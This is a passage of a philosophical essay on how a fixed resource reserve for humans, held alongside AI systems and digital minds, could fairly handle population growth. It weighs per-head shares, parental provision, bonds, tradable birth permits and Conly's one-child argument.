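The British political philosopher Barry (1997), in *Sustainability and intergenerational justice*, extends responsibility for population size from nations to generations. He measures sustainability per head, so a growing population would seem to oblige each generation to leave more for the next. He avoids this by treating population size as something people control and must answer for. On his account, justice requires each generation to leave enough for later people to live as well as it does, assuming the population does not grow. If later people let their numbers rise, they must bear the consequences themselves.

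This version of the view is the most useful for setting the size of a reserve, because it defines a fair fixed total as enough per head for the people alive when the reserve starts. But a population with many young people keeps growing for decades after couples stop having more than two children, because so many of them have yet to become parents. If the world goes from 8.2 billion people to a peak of around 10.5 billion, a reserve set for 8.2 billion would give each person 22 per cent less at the peak. Part of that fall would come from how young the population was when the reserve began, so it seems fairer to size the reserve for the peak.

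But someone born in Rawls's faster-growing society has half as much as someone born across the border, and chose neither their parents nor their country's birth rate. Within a single society, Rawls wants people with the same talents and willingness to try to have the same chance of a favoured position, whatever their class or origin. He does not extend this across borders, because his theory concerns the justice of societies, not the well-being of individuals. He says that the Law of Peoples is indifferent to a transfer between two just societies, even if it would help the worst-off person in the world. Anyone who thinks individuals are what matter will not accept this, and has a strong reason to want shares to be allocated per person.

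A better reply is that the slower-growing society's children are innocent too. They did not choose their neighbours' birth rate, and any transfer would come out of what they have. The growing society's children have a complaint, but it is against their own elders, who knew that the total was fixed. On the strict person-affecting view, that complaint is weaker for children who would not have existed in a smaller population, but not for a couple's first child, who would have existed anyway and would have had more.

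These replies are much stronger when applied to Rawls's two societies than to humanity and the holders of 99.99 per cent of everything. In his example, the transfer takes a third or more of what the society that gives it up has. The holders would lose only a tiny fraction of what they have, so they would find it harder to argue that the child's poverty is fairer than their own loss.

### Whether the holders of a reserve could control their numbers

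Rawls holds a people responsible for its population if it has a government able to act for it, and humanity has no such government. If humanity held the reserve as a single pool with equal shares per person, a country that stopped growing would get a smaller portion because others kept growing, a result Rawls found unacceptable between his two societies. Dividing the reserve into national portions would meet his condition better, since each people would then bear the effects of its own birth rate.

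A people also needs the means to affect its numbers. Rawls recommends giving women the vote, education and property, which requires control over elections, schools and courts. If AI systems, or the people who direct them, ran these institutions in the reserve, they would share responsibility for its birth rate and could not treat its growth as purely the residents' affair.

Fair terms matter as well. Rawls's peoples agree to their principles as equals, and the agreement requires nothing of them that would mean accepting inferiority or domination. Humans who took a reserve because they had no power to refuse would not have agreed in that sense. They might still be wise to limit their numbers to what it can support, but the other holders could not use the bargain to justify refusing them more.

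Rawls also conjectures that almost every society has enough resources to govern itself well if it is sensibly organized, but this may not hold if people lose their wages. He points to Japan, which does very well with few resources, and Argentina, which has many but may have serious difficulties. He treats the peoples of the Arctic as a rare exception. But Japan pays for its imports largely with what its people make and sell. If Korinek's forecast is right and labour loses much of its economic role, the people of a reserve might have little to sell, and the reserve's size would limit them much as scarce resources limit an Arctic people. They could still live well on a large enough reserve by keeping their numbers down, but if they outgrew it, they could not expect to make up the shortfall by working.

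## The view that the share grows with every birth

Rawls and Barry hold a growing group responsible for its numbers, but if humanity's reserve is fixed, much of the burden of growth falls on children who had no say in it. Supporters of a per-head share point out that such a child will need as much food, space and energy as anybody already alive. If humanity's guarantee is based on human needs, or on every human counting equally, it should provide as much for someone born in 2150 as for someone born in 2050.

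### Equal claims to what nobody made

Left-libertarians have developed this argument furthest. These political philosophers believe that people fully own themselves, while natural resources belong to everyone on some equal basis. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke allowed people to turn unowned land into private property if they left "enough and as good" for others. On Robert Nozick's looser reading, someone may take a resource if nobody ends up worse off than if it had stayed unowned. Gildea objects in *The Proper Meaning of Private Property* that one person could then justly come to own the whole world.

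Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, read Locke's condition as a demand for equal shares. No human made land, sunlight or minerals, so nobody starts with a better claim to them than anyone else. Leaving others enough for a decent life does not meet the condition, because if resources could give everyone a wonderful life and one person ruins most of them, the others still have a complaint. Luper-Foy (1992), in *Justice and Natural Resources*, also holds that everyone, including future generations, is entitled to an equitable share.

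On this view, the shares go to individuals. Suppose a generation of 10 people is followed by a last generation of 20. The philosopher Axel Gosseries tentatively suggests that each generation may use up half of the natural resources. Steiner and Vallentyne answer that justice holds between persons, so each of the 30 people may use a thirtieth, which gives the first generation a third. Rawls, by contrast, treats a people as a collective agent that keeps its territory however many members it has.

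Nobody knows how many people will ever live, so dividing everything among them in advance does not work. Gildea reports that the philosopher Michael Otsuka rejects this division because the number has no upper bound and each share would shrink toward nothing. Otsuka proposes a lifetime leasehold, under which people hold their share while they live but may not destroy it or leave it to their heirs. Because shares return at death, a reserve has to grow only with the number of people alive. If the population stays at 8.2 billion and everyone lives for 80 years, about 100 million people are born each year. If each of them instead received a share to keep or use up, humanity would need a second reserve as large as the first within 80 years.

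Gildea objects that Otsuka imagines generations that never overlap, so each finds the world unowned. A real baby may be born when everything already has an owner, and a child born after AI systems have come to hold nearly everything would be in much the same position. Steiner and Vallentyne deal with overlap by recalculating shares. Ten people who share 90 units may take 9 each, but once 20 more people arrive, a fair share is 3, and anyone holding more must give up the excess or pay compensation. On this view, each original holder's title to the other 6 units was conditional from the start, so transferring them to newcomers takes nothing the holder owned outright.

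Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, would put the principle into practice through a global fund. Owners of natural resources would pay in the value of what they hold, and everyone would have a right to an equal portion. He prefers a single grant of capital to a regular income because it lets people decide when to spend and how much to risk. Steiner (1987), in *Capitalism, justice and equal starts*, suggested paying the grant when a person reaches adulthood.

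Each person's claim begins when that person comes into existence, so this view does not require future people to have rights already. Having parents does not reduce the claim, although Steiner and Vallentyne think that parents who chose to have the child should provide the share first, and everyone else only if the parents fail to.

### An equal share of what, and among whom

The equal-claims argument divides a single total among more people as the population grows, so it does not support a constant amount per head. In Steiner and Vallentyne's example, the first ten people go from 9 units to 3. Under this argument, humanity's reserve grows only if others also hold shares of the total.

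If 100 humans and 900 digital minds share 10,000 units of resources equally, each has 10 units and humanity has 1,000. If the number of humans then doubles, each of the 1,100 claimants gets about 9.1 units, and humanity's total rises to about 1,820. That total has nearly doubled along with the human population, and everyone bears the small loss equally. But if the digital minds then multiply until there are 10,000 claimants in all, humanity's total falls to 200 units. Each person gets 1 unit but needs at least 4 to live.

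Humans could deny that digital minds have equal claims, but the theory gives them little basis for doing so. Steiner and Vallentyne assign rights to agents, meaning beings that can make their own choices, whatever their species. If AI systems are not agents, then humans have an equal claim to everything, which is far more than a reserve.

Otsuka's reading in *Self‐Ownership and Equality* is more favorable to humans. He takes "enough and as good" to require equal opportunity for welfare, so someone who needs more resources to live equally well has a claim to more of them. If a digital mind can live as well as a human on a hundredth of the energy, equal welfare requires giving the human a hundred times as much. The human share would still shrink as digital minds multiplied, though from a much higher starting point.

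The argument also covers only resources that nobody made, such as sunlight, land and matter. It supports a claim to these resources or their value, but gives newborns no automatic claim to the machines and goods that AI systems produce from them. A citizen's dividend tied to the output of computing power would need further justification.

### The best number of people for a fixed reserve

Equal claims to resources are a reason to provide for children who exist, but not a reason to have children. Steiner and Vallentyne deny that there is any general duty to have them, since someone who never comes into existence has no rights to violate. The total view does give a reason to have children, because it holds that more good lives make the world better, though how many more depends on the resources available.

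Take a reserve of R units shared equally among N people, so that each has c = R/N. Let w(c) be the well-being of a person with c units, and w′(c) the extra well-being that one more unit would bring. Adding a person adds w(c) to the total. It also takes c units away from the others, who value each unit at w′(c). The population is at its best size when the gain equals the loss:

w(c) = c × w′(c)

Suppose that well-being is logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources adds the same amount, and that z is the quantity on which life is just worth living. Then w(c) = ln(c/z), and w′(c) = 1/c. The right-hand side of the condition is therefore 1, which gives ln(c/z) = 1 and

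c = e × z ≈ 2.7 × z

The best population leaves each person with about 2.7 times the resources needed for a life just worth living. If such a life needs 4 units, the best population for a reserve of 1,000 units is about 92 people.

| People | Units each | Well-being each | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1.61 | 80.5 |
| 92 | 10.9 | 1.00 | 92.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.92 | 91.6 |
| 150 | 6.7 | 0.51 | 76.6 |
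| 200 | 5 | 0.22 | 44.6 |
| 250 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If the population grows from 100 to 200 and the reserve stays fixed, the total halves. If the reserve also doubles, everyone keeps 10 units and the total rises to about 183. The growing reserve therefore looks much better on the total view, but this comparison ignores where the extra 1,000 units came from.

A large reserve leaves far more room for population growth. If a person needed 1 kilowatt for a life just worth living, the best population for the Sun's whole output would be about 1.5 × 10²³ people with 2.7 kilowatts each. Reaching that population at 1 per cent annual growth would take about 3,050 years, and until then someone who holds the total view would welcome every good life added.

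*Optimum population size*, by the Oxford philosopher Greaves, sets out the general condition for the best population size and compares it with other views. On the averagist view, which ranks outcomes by average well-being, the best population for a fixed stock of resources is one person, since each additional person would lower the average. Real societies need more people, because a tiny group cannot support printers, engineers or doctors. Average well-being therefore rises with population at first and later falls, and the averagist would choose the size at which it peaks. On the total view, the best size is larger but still finite.

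Greaves treats the fixed stock as unrealistic for an ordinary economy, because people produce most of what they consume. It may suit a reserve for humans living alongside AI rather well, because if human labour earns little, an extra person adds consumption but hardly any output. She also reports that in a 1969 model by the economist Partha Dasgupta, where people save, invest and produce, the best long-run population leaves each person with the same multiple of z as the fixed stock does.

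The multiple depends on how quickly extra resources lose value, which economists measure with a number, η, that is higher when the loss is faster. Greaves treats values of η between 1.5 and 4 as plausible, and finds that in this range each person in the best population has between 1.5 and 2.25 times the resources needed for a life just worth living. The logarithm is the case where η is 1. In general the multiple is η^(1/(η−1)), so at η = 0.1, where an extra unit is worth almost as much to a rich person as to a poor one, it is about 13. Anyone who thinks that people can turn energy into extra years of life almost without limit should therefore want a smaller and much richer population than the logarithmic calculation suggests.

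A common objection to the total view is the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than any number of excellent ones. Greaves points out that the best population under real limits need not consist of such lives. But people with 2.7 times the minimum needed for a life worth living would still have far less than the fortunes they would get under most proposals for a reserve.

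### When digital minds produce well-being more cheaply

The calculation changes once the reserve can grow at someone else's expense. Suppose a digital mind can live as well as a human on 1/120 of the energy, the ratio in Shulman and Bostrom's example. The extra 1,000 units that let humanity grow from 100 to 200 people add about 92 to total well-being. Given to digital minds, the same units could support about 11,000 lives at the best level, adding about 11,000. On the total view, both the human births and the original reserve are then large losses. Shulman and Bostrom accept that a simple utilitarian would have to transfer all resources to such beings and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful to those beings. Even inside a fixed reserve, a consistent holder of the total view would want the residents to create digital minds and stop having children.

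All of this assumes that digital minds have well-being. If they have none, the resources they hold add to total well-being only through what they do for humans and animals. The total view would then favour expanding the human population until it used everything the AI systems hold, with each person receiving 2.7 times the minimum. The view therefore implies that there should be either no humans or as many as the universe can support reasonably well, depending on an unsettled question about machine consciousness. Defenders of a per-head share would have a stronger argument in the child's equal claim, which does not depend on whether it was good to create the child.

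### Claims that multiply

The main objection to the view is that giving each new being a share leads to more claimants. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if copying drove wages below what humans can live on, transfers would become a matter of life and death, while population growth would make the claims on them "effectively insatiable". *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book, summarises his argument that if a shared fund pays something to every newcomer, whether a baby, an emulated brain or another kind of AI, the number of claimants will probably grow until resources run short.

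Hardin worried about selection against reproductive restraint, and the same selection occurs here, except that each new member also brings the group a payment. If each claimant receives 10 units and can live on 4, growth speeds up until the pool can pay each claimant no more than 4. One commenter on the post observes that continually redistributing away from groups that restrict their fertility ensures the Repugnant Conclusion, which most supporters of the redistribution also reject.

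The obvious reply is to reserve per-head claims for humans, whose births are slow. Shulman and Bostrom themselves note that a fully formed copy can replace a digital mind at once, while it takes nine months to produce "a drooling baby". A woman can have only a limited number of children, and payments do not change that limit.

The length of this delay depends on the growth rate. World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, and Greaves calculates that if it had continued at that rate from 1965, there would be 48 billion people in 2100 and 350 billion in 2200. The table shows how long a per-head share would take to raise humanity's portion from 0.01 per cent if total resources did not grow. Its fastest human growth rate, about 5.5 per cent a year, comes from assuming eight surviving children per couple and 25 years between generations.

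| Growth of the population | Reaches 1% of resources | Reaches all resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 460 years | 920 years |
| 2% a year | 230 years | 460 years |
| Eight surviving children per couple | 83 years | 166 years |
| Doubling every year, as copies might | 7 years | 13 years |

Biology limits how fast humanity's claims can grow, but not how large they can become. Human claims would take decades or centuries longer to grow than those of digital minds. That is enough time for a per-head guarantee to work through several lifetimes, and for its terms to change if births surge, but not enough for a promise meant to last forever. A stable population now would not rule out this growth. If 99 per cent of people kept their numbers constant and 1 per cent grew by 3 per cent a year, the growing group would match the rest in about 150 years and would push humanity's claim to everything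 in about 460. That assumes the group's descendants keep having large families and nobody leaves it, which may be a lot to assume over fifteen generations.

The technology that makes a reserve necessary might also remove the biological limit. Artificial wombs could separate births from pregnancy, and a copy of a human brain would raise the question of who counts as human. Shulman and Bostrom cite the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. On that principle, a faithful emulation of a person has as good a claim as the person, and it can be copied as quickly as software. A rule that granted shares only for biological births would need a justification other than moral status, such as keeping the pool from running out.

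That need suggests a ceiling. If humanity's share grew with each birth but stopped at 1 per cent of all resources, it would be enough to give each of 820 billion people as much as today's reserve provides per person. The population would take about 460 years to reach that size at 1 per cent growth a year. Other holders would give up less than a hundredth of what they have.

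## The view that people may have children but parents must pay for the extra claims

A ceiling on the reserve limits how much other holders can lose, but below the ceiling parents still give up almost nothing for a new child's claim. Some philosophers would let people have children freely and guarantee each child a share, but require the parents to provide it.

### Who pays for a birth

Suppose N people divide a reserve of R units equally. A birth cuts each share from R/N to R/(N + 1), so each existing person loses R/(N(N + 1)). Together they lose R/(N + 1), which is the newcomer's share, and the two parents lose only 2/N of that amount. When 100 people share 1,000 units, the child receives about 9.9 units, of which the parents give up about 0.2 and the other 98 people about 9.7. Among 8.2 billion people, the parents would give up one part in 4.1 billion of the child's share. If the reserve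 instead grew with the population so that each person's share stayed the same, the parents would lose nothing.

Economists use the term "negative externality" for a cost that falls on people who had no part in a decision. If the parents bore the full cost of their children's extra claims, everyone else would keep 10 units each and the family would live on the couple's 20.

| Children of one couple | Equal division, each person | Parents pay, each family member | Parents pay, everyone else |
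|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 units | 6.7 units | 10 units |
| 2 | 9.8 units | 5 units | 10 units |
| 3 | 9.7 units | 4 units | 10 units |
| 4 | 9.6 units | 3.3 units | 10 units |

At the subsistence level of 4 units, the couple can support three children at home but not four.

### The case for charging parents

John Stuart Mill gave an early version of the argument in chapter V of *On Liberty* (1859), where he applies his principle that the state may restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others. He thought that in an overpopulated country, or one that soon will be, having more than a very small number of children lowers wages by adding competitors for work. He called this "a serious offence against all who live by the remuneration of their labour" and concluded that the state could forbid couples to marry unless they showed that they could support a family.

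If people in a reserve earn little from work, newcomers would do little harm by lowering wages, but they would take units directly from everyone else. That harm is easier to measure than the lower wages Mill worried about, so his argument may suit a fixed reserve better than it suited Victorian England.

Later philosophers argued from equality. Luck egalitarians think that society should compensate people for bad luck but not for the results of their own choices. Eric Rakowski, in *Equal Justice* (1991), treats raising children as a personal choice and leaves the cost with the parents. Paula Casal and Andrew Williams, who named such views Parental Provision, argue that society may share the cost under certain conditions but is not required to.

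Steiner and Vallentyne argue from a case in which two people have 30 units of natural resources each. If one of them uses up 20 of his units, he cannot demand an equal split of the remaining 40, because he had a right to an equal share at the start, not to a new division whenever he runs low. If he creates a third person instead, they think he cannot demand that all three now take 20. The other person keeps 30, the newcomer also has a right to 30, and the creator must give the newcomer all 30 of his own units. Their recalculation of shares from 9 units to 3 as newcomers arrive applies to people who come into existence by natural forces, with nobody responsible for them.

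In *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*, the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti extends the case by another generation. If everyone provides for the new people, the childless person's share falls from 30 units to 20 and then to 15. If only the parents do, he keeps his 30, and the other 30 pass from parent to child to grandchild.

Parents who can earn or invest may be able to provide for extra children and still have something left. Bruce Ackerman imagined a million people on a spaceship with a million grains of manna. In his view, they may have two million children if they invest well enough to have two million grains when the children come of age. If resources come from a fixed reserve and human labour earns little, parents could save only from the shares they receive. Suppose everyone gets 10 units a year for 80 years, or 800 units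 in a lifetime. In a stable population, deaths release enough shares for about two children per couple. A third child would need another 800 units, half of what the couple will receive in their lifetimes.

Vallentyne (2002), in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, argues that parents owe their child nothing special beyond a life worth living, although they share in everyone's general duty to promote equality. He argues that they also owe other people the cost of any help that equality would require for a child with below-average prospects. Without this duty to others, one person could create millions of clones with lives barely worth living, and equality would oblige everybody else to give up resources until all were poor.

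Vallentyne thinks the issues are basically the same for any being with moral standing, including animals that people create in a laboratory. On that view, whoever copies a digital mind would have to provide for the copies, which would remove the incentive to multiply claims on a common pool. But no single person could pay for millions of clones, and Steiner and Vallentyne hold everyone else liable for whatever the makers cannot provide. Collecting payment afterwards therefore fails when someone makes copies on a huge scale, which is the case that makes the duty look necessary. The rule would need some control before the copies are made.

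### Children as public goods

Opponents reply that parents already do other people a service. Rolf George, in *Who Should Bear the Cost of Children?* (1987), described children as "production goods, capital investments" that cost a great deal to raise and then, as free adults, benefit everyone, for example by paying for pensions. The economist Nancy Folbre called children public goods, meaning goods that people can enjoy whether or not they helped provide them. On this argument, non-parents are free-riding if they enjoy the benefits and leave the cost to parents.

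This argument depends on the principle of fair play. Under this principle, which H. L. A. Hart and Rawls formulated, people who gain from a cooperative scheme should do their part in it. Robert Nozick objected that people could then create obligations for others by giving them benefits they had not asked for. In his example, neighbours take turns producing a radio programme and expect a man who would rather not take part to take a turn too.

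Casal and Williams doubt that the principle covers parents. *Fair Play, Coercion, and the Costs of Children* sets out two conditions critics have drawn from their work. One is that people who provide a benefit must intend it for others, while most parents are thinking of themselves and their child. The other is that both sides must belong to a cooperative venture, while parents seem to decide on their own to have children who happen to benefit the neighbours.

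Olsaretti (2013), in *Children as Public Goods?*, sees some merit in the public goods argument but thinks a different one is stronger. She argues that parents have a claim to compensation because the state deliberately makes their grown children share part of their earnings with everyone, through pensions for instance. *Fair Play, Coercion, and the Costs of Children* objects that these children will also draw on the welfare system, so their parents may have provided no net benefit to it.

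In her chapter on population size, Olsaretti raises two further objections to Parental Provision. First, if only your parents owe you your share, your fellow citizens ideally owe you nothing, and childless people owe nothing to future generations. Childless people could even consume as lavishly as they liked, an odd result for environmentalists who favour charging parents. Second, most of what people share is produced by work, which would soon stop if nobody had children. A non-parent who complains that there are too many children is usually complaining that he benefits less from other people's children than he would if there were fewer, and he has no right to that benefit. She allows that his complaint may seem defensible where the goods exist whether or not anyone has children, as the 60 units do.

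### When AI does the work

If AI systems produce nearly everything people consume, the size of a fixed reserve does not depend on anybody's children. Grown children no longer pay for other people's pensions, so the state has no earnings of theirs to redistribute. Olsaretti's second objection and her argument from pensions then lose most of their force, and the simple case of Steiner and Vallentyne becomes fairly realistic.

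Bou-Habib and Olsaretti, in *Children or Migrants as Public Goods?*, consider a milder threat, that a country could admit migrants instead of raising more children. They conclude that this undermines the argument for encouraging births but not the argument from fairness. With migration, children still grow up to contribute something that non-parents enjoy. If AI did most of the work, they would have much less to contribute, so the argument from fairness would weaken too.

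Other people may still value the company, ideas and care of a younger generation, or simply want humanity to continue. These benefits matter most when there are few births, so the thousandth child probably adds more than the ten-billionth. The size of the benefits also limits how much others can fairly be asked to contribute. If a child takes 10 units and gives others benefits worth 1, the others owe the parents about 1 unit, not 10. Shields (2025) complains in *Children as Public Goods* that theorists had asked who should share the costs without asking how much they should contribute. In a reserve, the second question matters more.

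Society expects parents to provide intensive, intimate care for eighteen years or longer, and the legal scholar Anne Alstott argues that a fair society owes them something for accepting that burden. This claim does not depend on what children later produce, so it still holds unless AI also takes over parenting. But it supports help with upbringing, and most of a person's claim on a reserve comes after childhood. At 10 units a year, someone who lives to 80 uses 180 units by the age of 18 and 620 afterwards. Most writers on the costs of children assume that society as a whole should meet people's claims as adults, so much of their dispute is about the smaller share used in childhood.

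Olsaretti's objection about what citizens owe one another also still applies. Nobody with a share in the reserve made it. A childless resident who wants protection from dilution is defending a share he received for being human, and the newborn is human too. The parents' choice is a good reason to charge them first, but it does little to show that everyone else owes the child nothing.

### Shares that pass down through families

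The simplest way to make parents bear the extra claims is to divide the reserve once and let families pass down their shares. If a couple has k children, each child inherits 2/k of what a parent had. With four children per couple, the share halves every generation, as can happen when heirs keep subdividing reserved land. A starting share of 400,000 stars would take about 94 generations, or more than 2,300 years, to shrink to 10 kilowatts per person.

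In a small reserve, this rule soon impoverishes the descendants of large families. Suppose 1,000 people have 10 units each, and parents divide their units among their children. Half of the couples have one child and half have four, and their children do the same and marry within their own group. Two generations later, 125 people have 40 units each and 2,000 people have 2.5 each, too little to live on. The larger group has done nothing to deserve this, and because it outnumbers the smaller group sixteen to one, it could vote to divide the reserve again.

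Longer lives would make matters worse, because parents would still need their portions when their children and grandchildren came of age. If nobody died and every couple had two children, three generations would be living on each original share once the grandchildren were grown, with 3.3 units per person.

Steiner and Vallentyne would not accept this version, since they hold everyone liable when parents cannot provide an equal share. They also deny that the dead have any right to leave property. They would tax gifts that give some people a better start than others, though usually at less than 100 per cent, because a full tax would give people less reason to build up wealth. Taxing the 125 rich grandchildren's inheritances to help the 2,000 would make small families pay for large ones, which charging parents was meant to prevent.

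Parental Provision does allow everyone to step in when a child has too little. Olsaretti describes this as a last resort: society accepts an injustice to non-parents to avoid a presumably greater injustice to children. Raising the 2,000 people to 4 units each would take 3,000 of the smaller group's 5,000 units. If they again had four children per couple, the next generation of 4,000 would need 16,000 units, more than the whole reserve. A rule that charges parents and also guarantees a minimum would slow the growth of claims only as far as parents could pay or the charge led them to have fewer children.

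### Taxes, withheld shares and bonds

A tax could take each child's share out of the parents' income, perhaps starting with the third child. It would be easy to collect where everyone lives on payments from the reserve, but it would take resources from the household that feeds the child. Vallentyne considers the objection that such duties bear hardest on the poor. He says that people who became poor by their own choices after an equal start have no complaint, while those who started with less are entitled to help that should, in principle, leave them with no net disadvantage. This answers the objection only if they receive the help. Thoma (2012), in *Luck Egalitarianism and Procreation*, argues that it seems unacceptable to charge parents in full when an unequal society has already disadvantaged them. The philosopher Hodgson mentions that richer parents might subsidise poorer ones, which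 would spare both poor families and people without children.

The managers of a reserve could instead withhold the share of a third or later child, as some governments have limited benefits for larger families. While the child lives at home, this affects the family in the same way as a tax equal to the full share. But if the managers never pay the withheld share, the child becomes an adult without one because of a decision its parents made. Steiner and Vallentyne's guarantee of an equal share rules this out.

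Like Mill's marriage laws, a bond would apply before the birth. The couple would deposit enough to fund the child's share, and the money would be safe even if they later became poor. The same rule could apply to anyone who wanted to copy a digital mind, which would solve the problem of the millions of clones. But a couple who saved half of their 20 units a year would need 80 years to deposit the 800 units for a third child. Olsaretti notes that where resources cannot grow, Parental Provision is likely to mean that people must not have children at all. In this small reserve, the bond would come close to a two-child limit with exceptions for the rich. Tradable birth permits would raise a similar worry about wealth.

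The bond could instead cover less than an equal share. At 4 units a year it would total 320 units, but a couple would need 32 years to save that, still too late for most to have the child. If each person held 400,000 stars, a couple could fund a very comfortable life for a child with a tiny fraction of what they had. The middle view therefore leaves people free to have children in practice only if the reserve is large and parents owe the child enough to live well rather than an equal share.

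Some couples would have a child without paying, and Vallentyne thinks the state may in principle enforce parents' duties. He thinks nobody may enforce a child's own right if that would make the child worse off, but this exception does not cover the debt that parents owe to others. Collecting that debt from a family with 4 units a head would leave the child hungry. He also limits the duties to people who create a child voluntarily, so a woman whose pregnancy results from rape would owe nothing, while the staff of a fertility clinic might owe something. Olsaretti likewise assumes that parents choose freely and do not face unjust inequalities of sex or wealth. A fair charge would therefore require someone to judge whether each birth was a free choice, and who made it.

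## The view that a population limit can be a fair condition, and the view that none can

Charging parents can limit births indirectly, at least in a small reserve. Some writers would rather limit births openly, and argue that a fair limit deprives no one of anything they had a right to. Others reject every population limit, whoever sets it.

### Conly's case against a right to a second child

In *One child*, an article that condenses her book of the same name, Conly (2016) argues that couples have no right to more than one child while the world is heading for overpopulation. She had in mind a United Nations projection of 11.2 billion people in 2100, and expected climate change, water shortages, exhausted soils and perhaps hunger. The bioethicist Rieder, reviewing the book in *Sarah Conly, One Child*, explains that if the world is not overpopulated now, her argument applies if and when it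 becomes so.

Conly thinks that anyone who claims a right has to justify it, either by basic interests or by autonomy. People have a right to food because nobody can live decently while starving, but this gives them no right to lobster and champagne. In the same way, even if most people need to raise a child to live well, which she doubts, one child meets that need. Autonomy, the freedom to live by one's own values, can justify a right to harm oneself, or to harm others a little, but not to do devastating harm. For example, a right to practise one's religion does not cover human sacrifice. As the environmental philosopher Cafaro stresses in his review, she accepts that people have a right to procreate, and disputes only how far it extends.

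Conly does not think this permits every means of enforcement. If you could stop someone from crossing a far corner of your field only by shooting them, you may not shoot, even though they have no right to be there. Forced abortion and sterilisation are likewise wrong, because people keep their right to bodily integrity however many children they have. She would begin with education and access to contraception, then add tax breaks for one-child families and tax penalties or fines for larger ones. Some couples would pay and have a second child anyway, but laws against theft do not prevent all theft either. Once the population reached a sustainable size, she would aim for an average of two children per couple. She admits that some parents and children would be happier in larger families, but thinks they would lose more in an overpopulated world.

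In a reserve, the comparison with food also counts against a limit. Someone who owns 400,000 stars and objects that a neighbour's third child will leave them with slightly fewer is demanding a luxury, like lobster. Conly's argument supports a limit only when more births would threaten other people's chance of a decent life, and 100 people sharing 1,000 units are still some way from that point.

Rieder doubts that harm limits the right in the way Conly's argument requires. He argues that among 7.3 billion people, one more child makes virtually no difference to anybody, and that climate change is harmful only because billions of people emit trillions of tons of greenhouse gases. A couple who have a second child contribute to a massive harm without harming anyone themselves, and it is less clear that contributing limits their rights. The philosopher John Nolt has estimated that an average American's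 lifetime emissions cause the suffering or death of one or two future people, but Rieder finds it implausible that one person is responsible for that harm.

Rieder's objection is weaker for a fixed reserve. Each birth takes exactly one share from the others combined, whereas the damage from a ton of carbon depends on where it ends up and on what everyone else emits. Spread over 8.2 billion people, the loss of one share is too small for anyone to notice, but a billion births cut everyone's share by 11 per cent. Governments already tax people for small contributions to a large harm without proving that any single contribution hurt somebody. Rieder's objection is therefore stronger against punishing parents for a second child as a wrong than against charging them for it.

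### Birth permits that people can sell

In *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century* (1964), the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed a market in rights to have children, though he admitted that the idea mostly amused people. Each girl approaching maturity would receive certificates for about 2.2 children, or whatever number would keep the population level. Each certificate would cover a tenth of a child, so a woman would need ten to have one child legally. People who wanted large families would buy from people who wanted small ones or none. If people's wishes fit within the total, the price would be zero. Boulding thought that the market would even out incomes over time, because "the rich would have many children and become poor" while the poor sold their certificates. He would also have given grants to people too poor to buy certificates.

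The direction of the payments depends on the price of the permits. De la Croix and Gosseries (2009) found in *Population Policy Through Tradable Procreation Entitlements* that expensive permits benefit the poor, while cheap ones benefit the rich. In their 2006 working paper, they model each child as taking up a fixed fraction of an adult's time. Skilled parents lose more wages by having a child, so they have fewer children. When permits are cheap, poorer couples still want more children than their allowance covers and have to buy permits from richer ones. When permits are expensive, the price weighs more heavily on a poor couple's budget, so they have fewer children and sell permits.

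Suppose ten poor couples would have 30 children between them and ten rich couples 15, and each group receives permits for 20. If the poor couples cut back to 25 children and the rich still have 15, the poor buy five permits from the rich. Now suppose each group receives permits for only 12. The price might rise until the poor have 11 children and the rich 13, with the rich buying one permit from the poor. A strict limit can therefore leave poor people with more income than a mild one, but only because more of them accept money to have fewer children than they wanted.

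In a reserve that pays everyone the same income, permit sales would move money from people who want large families to people who want small ones. Unlike a bond, a permit sets nothing aside for the child. It fixes the number of births and lets the price vary, whereas a charge does the reverse. The market would also have to exclude AI systems and their owners. Otherwise, whoever held the other 99.99 per cent of resources could outbid every couple for permits and end human reproduction through voluntary sales.

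Permits control births, but the size of a population also depends on deaths. De la Croix and Gosseries report that the demographer David Heer noticed this in 1975 and suggested letting the government buy permits to correct the total. Heer also wanted the government to buy a permit for every unlicensed baby, which would keep births on target without punishing the family. If people stopped dying, the limit on births would have to be much lower. To keep the 1,000-unit reserve within its safety margin of 208 people, 100 immortal people who had not yet had children, and their descendants, could average only about 1.04 children per couple, far below Boulding's 2.2.

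### From the baby reactor to digital minds, and back

Shulman and Bostrom imagine a reactor that makes a baby out of garden debris every few minutes, which would let people quickly exhaust a welfare system. They think societies might then require prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs, or hand out reproductive permits by quota. If people could make exact copies of themselves, constitutions would probably change too, so that nobody could win an election by manufacturing voters. Someone who made copies might have to share one vote with them. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that if such rules would be acceptable for humans with these abilities, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds with the same abilities.

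To guard against prejudice, they suggest testing any rule for digital minds by asking whether people could endorse it for other minds in the same circumstances. A limit on copying can pass this test because it depends on how fast the copies multiply and whether their makers can support them, and it would apply equally to humans who reproduced that way.

Real humans do not reproduce that way, so the argument does not justify limiting their births. A rule could, regardless of species, bar any family line from growing by more than 6 per cent a year unless it pays for the newcomers' shares. Digital minds that doubled every year would exceed that limit, but humans would stay under it even if every couple had eight surviving children. Bostrom and Shulman likewise think that the ease of copying may call for different rules for digital minds than for otherwise equivalent biological ones. They add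 that firms and states that make digital minds may lack a parent's sympathy for them, so society would have to regulate copying even if its only aim were to prevent bad lives, a reason that applies to far fewer human births.

But under a per-head share, a steadily growing human population would also claim everything eventually, only centuries later than fast-copying minds would. If humans had limited digital minds because their claims would exhaust the pool, digital minds could fairly ask humans to accept a limit when human claims came close to exhausting it too. Digital minds would have no reason to ask this in the first century, but they would have one immediately if humans began using artificial wombs at anything like the reactor's speed.

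### The case against any limit

Conly's opponents can accept everything she says about harm and still reject a limit because of what it takes to enforce one. Fines work on people who can pay them, but when a couple cannot or will not pay, the authority has to give up, take resources from the household that is feeding the child, or act before the birth. The last option means acting on a woman's body, as officials sometimes did under China's one-child policy.

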